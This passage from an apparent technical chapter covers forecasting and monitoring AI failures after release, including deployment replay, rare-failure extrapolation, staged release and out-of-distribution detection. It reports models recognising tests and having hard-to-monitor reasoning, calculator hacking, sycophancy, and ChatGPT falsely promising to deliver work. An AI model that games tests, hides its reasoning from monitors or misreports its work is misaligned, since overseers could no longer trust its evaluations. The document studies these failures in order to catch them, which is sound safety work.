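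The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect copy of the live service, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error in the forecast for calculator hacking. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference in the software used to run the model, and OpenAI has since fixed that difference. If so, later forecasts should be much better, but the published results don't yet include any made with the new software.

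Changes in the conversations had only a small effect, which is encouraging, but these models succeeded one another within months and people used them in much the same way. A new tool or a much more capable model could change what people ask for far more. Even with one model, rates often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this. The team therefore thinks replaying only the most recent conversations would have worked better.

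The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has been tested less. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team found in retrospect that the audit would have caught it before release, but this is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. An audit of 700,000 live conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new, and the team concluded that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The conclusion assumes that the audit detects anything that appears at least 10 times, which nobody has shown.

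### Does the model notice the replay?

Using real conversations should make a test harder for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for any thoughts about how it was being overseen or graded.

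| Measure | Live use | Replay | Purpose-built tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

The model recognised the purpose-built tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". In many of the live conversations that it mistook for tests, people were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The replay scored slightly lower than live use on all three measures. One commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes this to tool errors and other surprises, which can make a model suspect a test.

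If a model suspects a test about equally often in the replay and in live use, evaluation awareness can't explain much of the difference in its behaviour. This gives replay a substantial advantage over ordinary safety tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, said the low rates of misbehaviour it found in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model recognised tests so often. The news site Transformer, which reported this, also describes Astra's written reasoning as much harder to monitor than before. Replaying conversations doesn't solve that problem. For behaviours such as fabricating facts, the grader checks the model's reasoning for signs that it acted knowingly, so a model that conceals its reasoning could get a falsely low score.

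### Simulating the tools

An agent that writes software may call hundreds of tools in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the real files could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses. They took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex and replayed the last part of each with GPT-5.5 as the new model.

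To make the responses more realistic, they gave the tool simulator four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that it could repeat the real result if the new model made the same request;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a searchable collection of real tool requests and responses from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

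They then showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the real ending and the simulated one in random order and asked which was real. Without the extra help, the judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of the extra help, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The simulated endings looked real to one judge, but that does not show that they lead to the same behaviour. The team also checked behaviour, and when GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use. OpenAI describes the replay rates as "just about, within error bars". The result is less certain for a new model that works differently, because the original conversation helps less once the model takes another path. The team used only tasks for which it had a complete copy of the code, and it would not have one for many outside users' tasks.

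### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so the team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, to test whether outsiders could do something similar. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. In 64% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader, as an outsider would have to, raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

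These results are surprisingly good for conversations with much older models in 2023 and 2024, but they don't carry over to agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most connected with long tasks and tools. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

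They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long and difficult conversations to expose serious misalignment, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Everyday conversations may reveal more about serious misalignment than one would expect, or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary faults such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. If it is the second, we can learn little from either ranking about rare and dangerous behaviour.

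### Extrapolating from near misses

A replay cannot measure a behaviour too rare to appear in it. OpenAI puts this limit at about one in 200,000 messages in its experiments. To forecast rarer failures, a developer needs to know how close the model came to failing when it behaved well.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this with the elicitation probability p of a query, which is the probability that a randomly drawn response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model that answers a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts will almost certainly pass a test that asks once, but its p is 0.001 rather than zero. They convert p to a score,

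ψ = −log(−log p)

where log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. It is −1.53 when p is 1%, 0.37 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 99%. A line drawn through the scores can therefore go on rising without ever implying a probability above 100%.

Let S(ψ) be the share of all queries that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of this share falls in a nearly straight line among the highest scores:

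log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative. The worst of n queries will typically score close to the level that one query in n exceeds, where S(ψ) = 1/n. This gives

log(1/n) = aψ + b

−log n = aψ + b

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print the last line with −b instead of +b, apparently a misprint. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a later paper, has the correct sign.

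To make a forecast, the developer estimates p for every query in a test set, fits the line to the ten highest scores and extends it to the number of queries expected after release. If a = −4.61 and b = −11.51, each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest score by 0.5.

| Number of queries | Highest score ψ | Worst query's p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
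| 10,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 37% |

A developer might see no failures in 100 test queries, yet still forecast that one of 100,000 live queries will cause a failure more than a third of the time it is run. Such a query matters most when an attacker can find and repeat it. Low probabilities can also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure.

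Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In a safety test, underestimates are usually more harmful than overestimates.

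The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. One reason is that the line depends on only ten queries, so a different random test set can give a noticeably different slope. Most of these experiments also measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key word, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

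### When the test set lacks a rare kind of query

The method assumes the test queries and the live queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test it when the distributions differ, and they point out that attackers may adapt to the model and users may put it to new uses.

Even when test and live queries come from the same distribution, a small test set can miss rare queries that matter. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to an unusual and very effective kind of attack. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case all ten points on the line will describe ordinary queries. A hundred thousand live queries will include about ten of the attacks, and their scores may be far above the line.

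Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that a missing kind of input like this makes the forecast too low, and they found the same error with real prompts. For WildChat prompts labelled as toxic, they measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all 11 models. This error is a serious concern because Jones and colleagues had found that their own forecasts were more often too high.

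They propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly divide a large collection of prompts into a small set and a large one, use the small set to forecast the worst scores in the large one, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They tested this on a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated release with 891 usually contained at least one. Their training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, compared with less than sixfold for training that only lowered the risk.

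A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed the safeguard against this and stopped reshuffling the prompts, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from 11% to over 50%. With the safeguard, that probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. A model might also learn to reveal the password later in its reply, after the part that is scored. To check for this, they generated 8,064 longer replies from each model in a harder version of the game. The original model revealed the password in 388 replies and the trained model in none.

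So far this works in models with up to 8 billion parameters. On the toxic prompts, a gentler form of training cut the squared error by a factor of about three. Training requires a large collection of the rare prompts, so the method helps more with new examples of a known kind of attack than with a kind nobody has collected.

### Making failures common on purpose

Importance sampling takes the opposite approach. As Feng and colleagues did with dangerous simulated drivers, the developer draws cases from a distribution q in which failures are common and weights each failure by P(x)/q(x), where P(x) is the probability of case x in the system under test. If h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

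failure rate = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The second sum is an average over cases drawn from q, so the weights exactly offset the extra failures.

For a language model, x is a response to a particular request. Angell and colleagues obtain q by changing the model. They record its activations on harmful and harmless examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model writes. A larger multiple makes harmful responses more common, but it also makes responses less like the original model's, so the weights vary widely and the estimate becomes noisy. They reduce this problem by blending the altered model with the original, or by switching back to the original after the first part of the response. With the best settings, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

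This makes it practical to estimate the chance of any harmful response instead of one fixed sentence, which removes one of the main limitations in Jones and colleagues' work. It also shows how much that chance depends on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the probability of a harmful response from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the rewording most likely to produce one.

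They then used 30% of the rephrased requests to forecast the worst of the remaining 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. However, the test was fairly easy. They split the rephrased requests at random, so almost every request in the second group also appeared in the first in different words. This is good evidence that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but it doesn't show that it can do so for new requests.

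A more dangerous weakness of importance sampling is that it works well only for failures that q makes common. Suppose a system has two kinds of failure, A and B, each with a probability of one in 100,000, and the developer knows only about A. The altered system produces A in one case in 100 and B in one case in 200,000. In 10,000 samples, A will appear about 100 times. Each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated probability of A will be about one in 100,000, with a standard error of about 10%. B has a 95% chance of not appearing, in which case the developer will confidently report about half the true failure rate.

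If B appears once, it counts as two failures and makes the estimate about ten times too high. The method is unbiased in the sense that the two errors cancel out over many repetitions, but this doesn't help a developer who runs it once. If q can't produce B at all, even the average is wrong. Angell and colleagues blend the original model into q, so every response the original can give remains possible, but some may still be very unlikely.

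One precaution is to draw some samples from the unaltered system and to use several versions of q, each aimed at a different kind of failure. Another concern, raised by Schwarzer and Niekum, is that causing many severe failures on purpose may be dangerous even during testing. This hardly applies to a text response that nobody acts on, but it does apply to an agent with real tools.

### Shadow running

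In shadow running, the new system receives live inputs and produces outputs, but nobody acts on them. The old system or a person stays in charge. A hospital could run a new sepsis model silently for a month, store its scores and compare them with what happened to the patients. Because no doctor sees the scores, they can't influence diagnosis or treatment. When a model already sends alerts, that influence makes it harder to evaluate.

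This avoids some of a replay's problems. The inputs are current and pass through the real service's software, so a fault like the one that probably spoiled the forecast for calculator hacking would be more likely to show up. It also reveals faults such as a laboratory result reaching the model an hour later than it did in the training data.

The drawback of shadow running is that the new system's decisions have no consequences. Suppose a shadow driving policy would have changed lanes when the human driver didn't. The next camera image still comes from the old lane, so the engineers never see what the policy would have done after the change. Shadow running therefore measures mistakes only in the situations the current driver reaches. As in imitation learning, a low error rate in those situations doesn't show that the policy could recover from its own mistakes. For an agent, the problem begins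 with its first real action, because it needs a result to continue and has to get one from a simulator.

### Staged release

A staged release lets the new system act only for some users or in some places. A developer might start with 1% of users, then expand to 10% and then everyone if the results stay good, keeping the old version ready to take over. A driverless-car company might begin on quiet streets in dry weather with a safety driver. This exposes the system to the consequences of its own actions while limiting how many people a failure can hurt.

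What a trial can show depends mainly on its size. If a failure has probability p in each independent case, the chance that it appears at least once in n cases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

| Cases in the trial | Failure in 1 of 10,000 | Failure in 1 of 1 million | Failure in 1 of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 30 million | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95% |

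A failure that occurs once in 10 million cases has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a trial of a million. A trial needs about 30 million cases to have a 95% chance of catching it, according to the rule of three, which sets the number of cases at 3/p for a failure with probability p.

Small trials are much better at checking forecasts of common problems than of rare ones. The forecast from the replay was that GPT-5.4 would show calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35. A trial of only 100,000 replies would probably have contained between 24 and 47 cases, far too many to be chance if the forecast had been right. A developer could grade that many replies soon after giving the model to a small share of users.

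Trial participants also have to resemble the system's later users. Volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, and testing a self-driving car only in one dry city provides little data on how it handles snow. Attackers may not bother with a product that few people use. Developers also have to measure the right thing. Users in OpenAI's trial of a GPT-4o update liked the model, but it was sycophantic.

Some effects appear only when most people use a system. For instance, an app that forecasts traffic jams might do very well with 1% of drivers and fail once everyone follows it. Even a large random trial would miss this unless it included a large share of the drivers in one area. To test for such effects, releasing a system to everyone in one town is better than releasing it to 1% of people everywhere.

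Each stage can also provide the data for forecasting the next. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use and extending the trend to estimate how much longer it can run at low risk. Because these queries come from real users, it is more plausible that they share a distribution with later ones, and the developer can refit the trend as more arrive. Expanding a release from 1% of users to all of them multiplies the number of queries by 100. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over an increase of the same size, from 900 queries to 90,000, and 86% of those for dangerous information were within a factor of ten. They have not tested the method on the billions of queries that a large service handles.

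## Noticing in operation that a system has left familiar ground

A trial of a million cases will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, so some failures will first appear after the system is in wide use. The world also keeps changing after release. Developers therefore need to notice trouble while a system is running, usually before they have the correct answers. They can check each input as it arrives, compare large batches of inputs with the training data, or look at how users respond.

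### Three scores for a single input

A classifier's final layer gives each class a number called a logit, and the class with the largest logit is the model's answer. Write f₁ to f_K for the logits of K classes. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = e^(fᵢ) / Σ e^(fⱼ)

A softmax classifier assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the maximum softmax probability is the largest of these. If it is only 40%, the input may be unfamiliar. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) describes this score as the field's de facto baseline.

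The energy score uses the same logits but keeps information that softmax discards:

E(x) = −log Σ e^(fⱼ)

A higher energy suggests a less familiar input. Suppose one image produces logits of 12, 4 and 2, and another produces 9, 1 and −1. The gaps between the logits are the same, so both images get a maximum softmax probability of 99.96%. Their energies are −12 and −9, so the second looks less familiar. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from a network trained on everyday objects. The network was 100% confident about a familiar image and 99% confident about a picture of a house number, but the familiar image had an energy of −11.19 and the house number had an energy of −7.11.

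The Mahalanobis distance looks one layer earlier, at the list of numbers φ (the features) from which the network calculates its logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses it to measure how far an input's features lie from the nearest class:

M(x) = smallest value over all classes c of (φ − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature list for class c in the training data, and C is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, the score is the sum of their squared distances from the average, measured in standard deviations. A feature that is 5 away from its average adds 25 to the score if its standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 if its standard deviation is 10.

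Each score needs a threshold. Developers usually set it on familiar held-out inputs, for example so that 5% of them raise a false alarm.

### Why a network can be confident far from its data

Softmax always divides 100% of the probability among the classes the network was trained on. A classifier for cats and dogs has no option for "neither", so it can label a fox a dog with high confidence if the fox looks much more like a dog than a cat.

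*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a more general result about ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative values and pass positive values on unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and applies one linear formula in each. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, every logit changes at a constant rate, so the gaps between the logits keep growing and the softmax probability of one class approaches 100%.

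For example, if two logits are 2d and d at distance d, the network's confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 99.3% at d = 5 and 99.995% at d = 10. Energy doesn't help, because it falls to about −2d, which makes the input look more familiar the further away it is.

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't be infinitely far from the training images, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues also found that training can reduce the problem. They added noise images to the training data and penalised confident answers to them, which lowered the networks' confidence on other unrelated images too.

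### Nearly familiar and obviously foreign inputs

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested many scores for detecting novel images on networks trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Two of their five sets of novel images contain new categories that resemble the old ones. The other three, which include close-ups of textures, are meant to be obviously foreign. The table shows the percentage of novel images that each score missed when 5% of familiar images raised a false alarm, averaged over three of the networks.

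| Network and type of novel image | Maximum softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B, nearly familiar | 54% | 41% | 37% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, obviously foreign | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 V1, nearly familiar | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| ResNet-50 V1, obviously foreign | 61% | 55% | 34% |
| ResNet-50 V2, nearly familiar | 81% | 95% | 65% |
| ResNet-50 V2, obviously foreign | 66% | 97% | 43% |

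(The Mahalanobis column uses a newer version, which first scales every feature list to the same length.)

A detector that raised alarms at random would miss 95%, so the energy score was useless on the second ResNet-50. The two ResNets differ only in how their developers trained them. Guglielmo and Masana also found that the energy score's AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.84 across ImageNet networks. A developer can't assume that a score that worked on an older network will work on a new one.

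Nearly familiar inputs are usually harder to detect than plainly foreign ones. A detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), built on a model that matches images with text, had an AUROC of 0.97 on textures but 0.84 on one of the nearly familiar sets. But detectors can also do worse on images that look more foreign to a person. With the ConvNeXtV2-B network, a detector using the Mahalanobis distance missed 29% of the textures and 25% of one nearly familiar set. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, *AOE* (2026) reports that maximum softmax probability did slightly worse on the foreign images (0.78) than on the nearly familiar ones (0.80).

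Lee and Kang show that training a detector on examples of novel images can make it worse at detecting novel images from other sources. On CIFAR-100, a linear detector trained this way on all the features reached an AUROC of 0.95 on further images from the same source but only 0.75 on sources it had not seen, where a score that used no novel examples reached 0.81. The trained detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. On ImageNet, it beat the untrained score on unseen sources, by 0.92 to 0.89, but remained far below the 0.99 it reached on familiar ones. Adjusting a single number on a separate set of novel images did not cause this problem.

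### When no detector can be guaranteed

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) investigated whether better algorithms could solve the problem of detecting novel inputs. A detector learns only from familiar inputs. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough training data, can get as close as we like to the lowest achievable error for every combination of familiar and novel inputs that might occur. They proved that no algorithm can do this in two broad situations, which they set out in full in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

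One difficulty is overlap, where a familiar case and a novel one can produce the same input. Suppose a clinic's model uses temperature and cough to tell colds from flu, and a new disease produces the same readings as flu. Whether to flag such a patient depends on how common the new disease is, and the training data contains no information about that.

Detection can also be impossible when familiar and novel inputs never overlap. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and if a gap could contain either rare familiar inputs or novel ones, the training data can't settle which. The proof that detection can be impossible here assumes that the detector's rules have limited flexibility, that any input could be flagged by at least one rule, and that some rule accepts infinitely many inputs as familiar. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection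 is learnable in this situation only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are too many possible images for this to help much in practice.

These theorems rule out a detector that works everywhere, but not one that works well in a particular hospital. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection becomes learnable if every novel input lies more than some known distance from every familiar one. The detector can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the familiar inputs.

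This fits the benchmark results, since nearly familiar inputs are the ones most likely to break the distance condition. However, when inputs have many features, those features can combine in so many ways that filling the gaps can take an impossible amount of data. The developer also has to know the distance in advance, which means knowing something about inputs nobody has seen.

### Fifty thousand alarms a day

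Even a very good detector can be impractical when novel inputs are rare. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, 100 of them novel, and its detector catches 95% of the novel inputs but wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones. Each day it flags 95 novel inputs and 49,995 familiar ones, so only about one alarm in 527 is real. If checking each alarm takes a minute, the service needs about 104 people working eight-hour days to check them all.

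In general, if a share r of inputs is novel, the detector catches a share c of them, and a share a of familiar inputs raises an alarm, then

share of alarms that are real = r c / [r c + (1 − r) a]

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 95 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

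The table makes detectors look better than they would in use because it holds the catch rate at 95%. A stricter threshold lowers false alarms but also misses more novel inputs, and the best combination in the ImageNet table already misses 37% of nearly familiar images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A team that can check 200 alarms a day needs to know how many novel inputs its detector catches at a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%. The AUROC is a poor guide to that because it averages over every threshold, including many that would raise more alarms than the team could check.

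How much the false alarms matter depends on what they trigger. Sending an input to a slower, more accurate model 50,000 times a day may be practical, but making a car brake that often is not. With a false alarm rate of 5%, a camera that takes ten pictures a second would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average, although the alarms would tend to come in bursts because consecutive pictures are so similar.

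### Testing a batch of inputs

A change may be obvious across a thousand inputs even if no single input looks odd. For example, if a spam filter scores 20% of held-out messages above 0.9 but 35% of this week's messages, something has probably changed. A two-sample test measures how unlikely such a difference would be if both samples came from the same distribution.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of detecting when images differ from the training data. The method that worked best overall reuses the classifier already running.

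1. Run the classifier on a held-out sample and a live sample, and keep the softmax probabilities for every class.
2. For each class, find the largest gap between the two samples in the share of inputs whose probability falls below any given value. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
3. Divide the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of classes, because more tests mean more chances of a false alarm.
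4. Report a shift if any class passes this stricter limit.

With ten classes and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the gap has to exceed about 24 percentage points if each sample has 100 inputs, or about 8 points if each has 1,000.

Rabanser and colleagues applied ten kinds of artificial shift to two collections of small images. They rotated images, added noise, removed some or all of a class or made adversarial changes, and varied the strength of the shift and the share of images affected. They compared the classifier's outputs with several alternatives, including the raw pixels and a domain classifier, a second network trained to tell held-out images from live ones.

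| Live images available | Shifts detected, classifier outputs | Shifts detected, raw pixels | Shifts detected, domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 36% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 72% | 67% |

With 100 live images, the best method detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones. A team with a working classifier can use this method without a new model or labels. But different inputs can produce the same classifier outputs, so the method can miss a shift that doesn't change those outputs.

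Two-sample tests can also miss rare novelties. A hundred novel inputs among a million can change any of these shares by at most 0.01 percentage points. Even with a million inputs in each sample, the test needs a gap of about 0.24 points to detect a change. A developer can therefore overlook rare novelties among false alarms when checking single inputs, and among ordinary variation when checking batches.

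### CUSUM

A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises a false alarm about every 20 days, and a much stricter test may take weeks to detect a real change. A sequential test handles this trade-off better because it accumulates evidence from day to day.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is a common choice. Let z be the day's average score, measured in standard deviations above its normal level. Starting from S = 0, the developer updates a running total each day:

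new S = max(0, old S + z − k)

The allowance k, often 0.5, makes the total S drift back towards zero on normal days. The developer raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. If the average rises by one standard deviation and stays there, S grows by about 0.5 a day. The following figures hold if the daily averages are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Threshold h | Average days between false alarms | Average delay, shift of 1 standard deviation | Average delay, shift of 0.5 |
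|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6 days | 17 days |
| 4 | 335 | 8 days | 27 days |
| 5 | 931 | 10 days | 38 days |

Raising the threshold by one makes false alarms nearly three times as rare and delays detection of the larger shift by only two days. A rule that triggers whenever a single day's value is more than three standard deviations above normal gives a false alarm about every 741 days and takes an average of 44 days to detect the same shift.

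The independence assumption often fails. If a public holiday raises a spam filter's scores for a week, CUSUM adds up seven related days as though each were independent evidence. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave detecting shifts in continuous data as an open problem. A developer can partly correct for this dependence by comparing each day with the same weekday or season in earlier data, or by replaying old records to set the threshold.

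### A detected shift may be harmless

The live distribution always differs at least slightly from the training distribution, so a test with enough data will eventually detect a shift, even one that does no harm. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one half of a full rotation, then ran it on photographs from the other half. Their test detected the shift, but the classifier was just as accurate. They also found a harmless shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, caused by sixes in the training set that lean slightly to the right.

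To judge the harm, they used the domain classifier to pick out the live images that looked least like the old ones, obtained correct labels for those and measured the original classifier's accuracy on them. This separated harmful shifts from harmless ones by labelling only a hundredth or a thousandth of the images. It is a sensible use of a small labelling budget, although accuracy on the most unusual images will often be lower than accuracy overall.

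The opposite mistake, missing a real change, is more dangerous. As Tamang and colleagues note, concept shift can leave the distribution of inputs unchanged, and then no test of the inputs will detect it.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Developers would rather track accuracy than inputs, but the correct answers needed to measure accuracy often arrive late or never. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. The simplest substitute is the model's average confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If a model is calibrated on a batch, its average confidence is an estimate of its accuracy on that batch.

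The crude spam filter introduced at the start of this subject, which blocks every message with a link, shows when this works. In its training data, it correctly classified 80% of messages with links and 95% of those without.

| Per 1,000 messages | With a link | Average confidence | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 200 | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Covariate shift | 500 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
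| Label shift | 65 | 94.0% | 94.7% |
| Concept shift | 200 | 92.0% | 82.0% |

The estimate is exact under covariate shift, because only the mix of messages has changed. It happens to be close under this label shift. Under concept shift, it doesn't change, even though the error rate more than doubles.

The method fails whenever confidence stops matching accuracy on live inputs. If a neural network becomes overconfident on unfamiliar images, its average confidence will overstate its accuracy, even if the correct labels haven't changed. Developers can recalibrate the model or use a more elaborate estimator, but no method that uses only the inputs and the model's outputs can detect a pure concept shift, because a change in the correct answers alone leaves that data the same.

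The remedy is to label a small random sample regularly, even when there are no alarms. With 100 labelled messages a week, the standard error of the filter's accuracy is about 3 or 4 percentage points, so a fall from 92% to 82% would probably be clear within two weeks.

### Failures that have no name yet

Labelling works when people know what a correct answer looks like, but a chatbot can fail in ways nobody has thought to check for, such as promising to work in the background when it can't. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for such failures in people's responses.

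1. Take past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.
2. Have a reasoning model, which Sheahan calls an AI judge, look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse.
3. Have the judge work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused this, and quote the evidence.
4. Group similar cases to find common problems.

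The judges don't need a list of failures to look for. They have reviewed millions of conversations in several languages. In one, ChatGPT kept promising to deliver work while the user waited several hours, then admitted that it couldn't do it. In another, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to continue. Each question was harmless alone, so a test of single replies would probably have missed the problem.

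Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave. Worsening mood is a useful clue, but it is a poor way to choose which conversations to check. If, for example, mood worsened in 5% of conversations, and 2% of those and 1% of the rest contained a violation, a judge that examined only the worsening conversations would see less than a tenth of all violations, and 98% of the conversations it examined would contain none. People also get upset when a model rightly refuses a request or gives them bad news.

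Some evidence suggests that the judges find real problems. Without being told what to expect, they reproduced known differences between models, such as GPT-5's cooler tone compared with GPT-4o. More capable judges also agreed more closely with human experts about how serious a problem was. But the test set contained a larger share of bad conversations than live use does. As with the 50,000 alarms, a larger share of the same judge's alarms would be false in live use, where problems are rarer.

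The method's main weakness is that people don't always notice or mind harm. GPT-4o's sycophantic update pleased many users, and a search for worsening moods would tend to miss those conversations. The harm may also fall on someone other than the user. In one of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT polished a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge found it only because the message sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls a "fortunate catch". An agent working alone may have no user to react.

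Judges can recognise some problems that users miss, so OpenAI could also give them a random sample of conversations in which nobody seemed unhappy. This would help with flattery or suspicious requests, where the evidence is in the text, but it would help less when the evidence appears later. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, ran what ChatGPT wrote, then reported that all the data was gone. The request was ambiguous, and Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been hard to detect without that complaint.

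## Repairing the gap after release

Once developers know where a system fails, the quickest repair is often to stop it from acting in those situations, which leaves the model unchanged. Other repairs change how much each training example counts, how much uncertainty the system reports, or the model's parameters. Developers have to retest more of the system when a repair changes more of it.

### Narrowing the operating domain

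Suppose a driverless taxi service makes a million trips, 2% of them in heavy rain. A dangerous error happens on one dry trip in 100,000 and one rainy trip in 1,000, so the service can expect about 10 errors in dry weather and 20 in rain. Refusing every rainy trip would prevent two thirds of the errors while cutting only 2% of the trips.

This assumes that the cars always recognise heavy rain. If they miss it on a fifth of rainy trips, 4,000 of those trips go ahead, with about four errors. If they also mistake 5% of dry trips for rainy ones, the service turns away 49,000 safe trips to avoid 16,000 risky ones. Rain is an easy case, because the company can check a weather forecast. A rule against entering confusing roadworks is harder to apply, because the car has to detect situations it interprets poorly.

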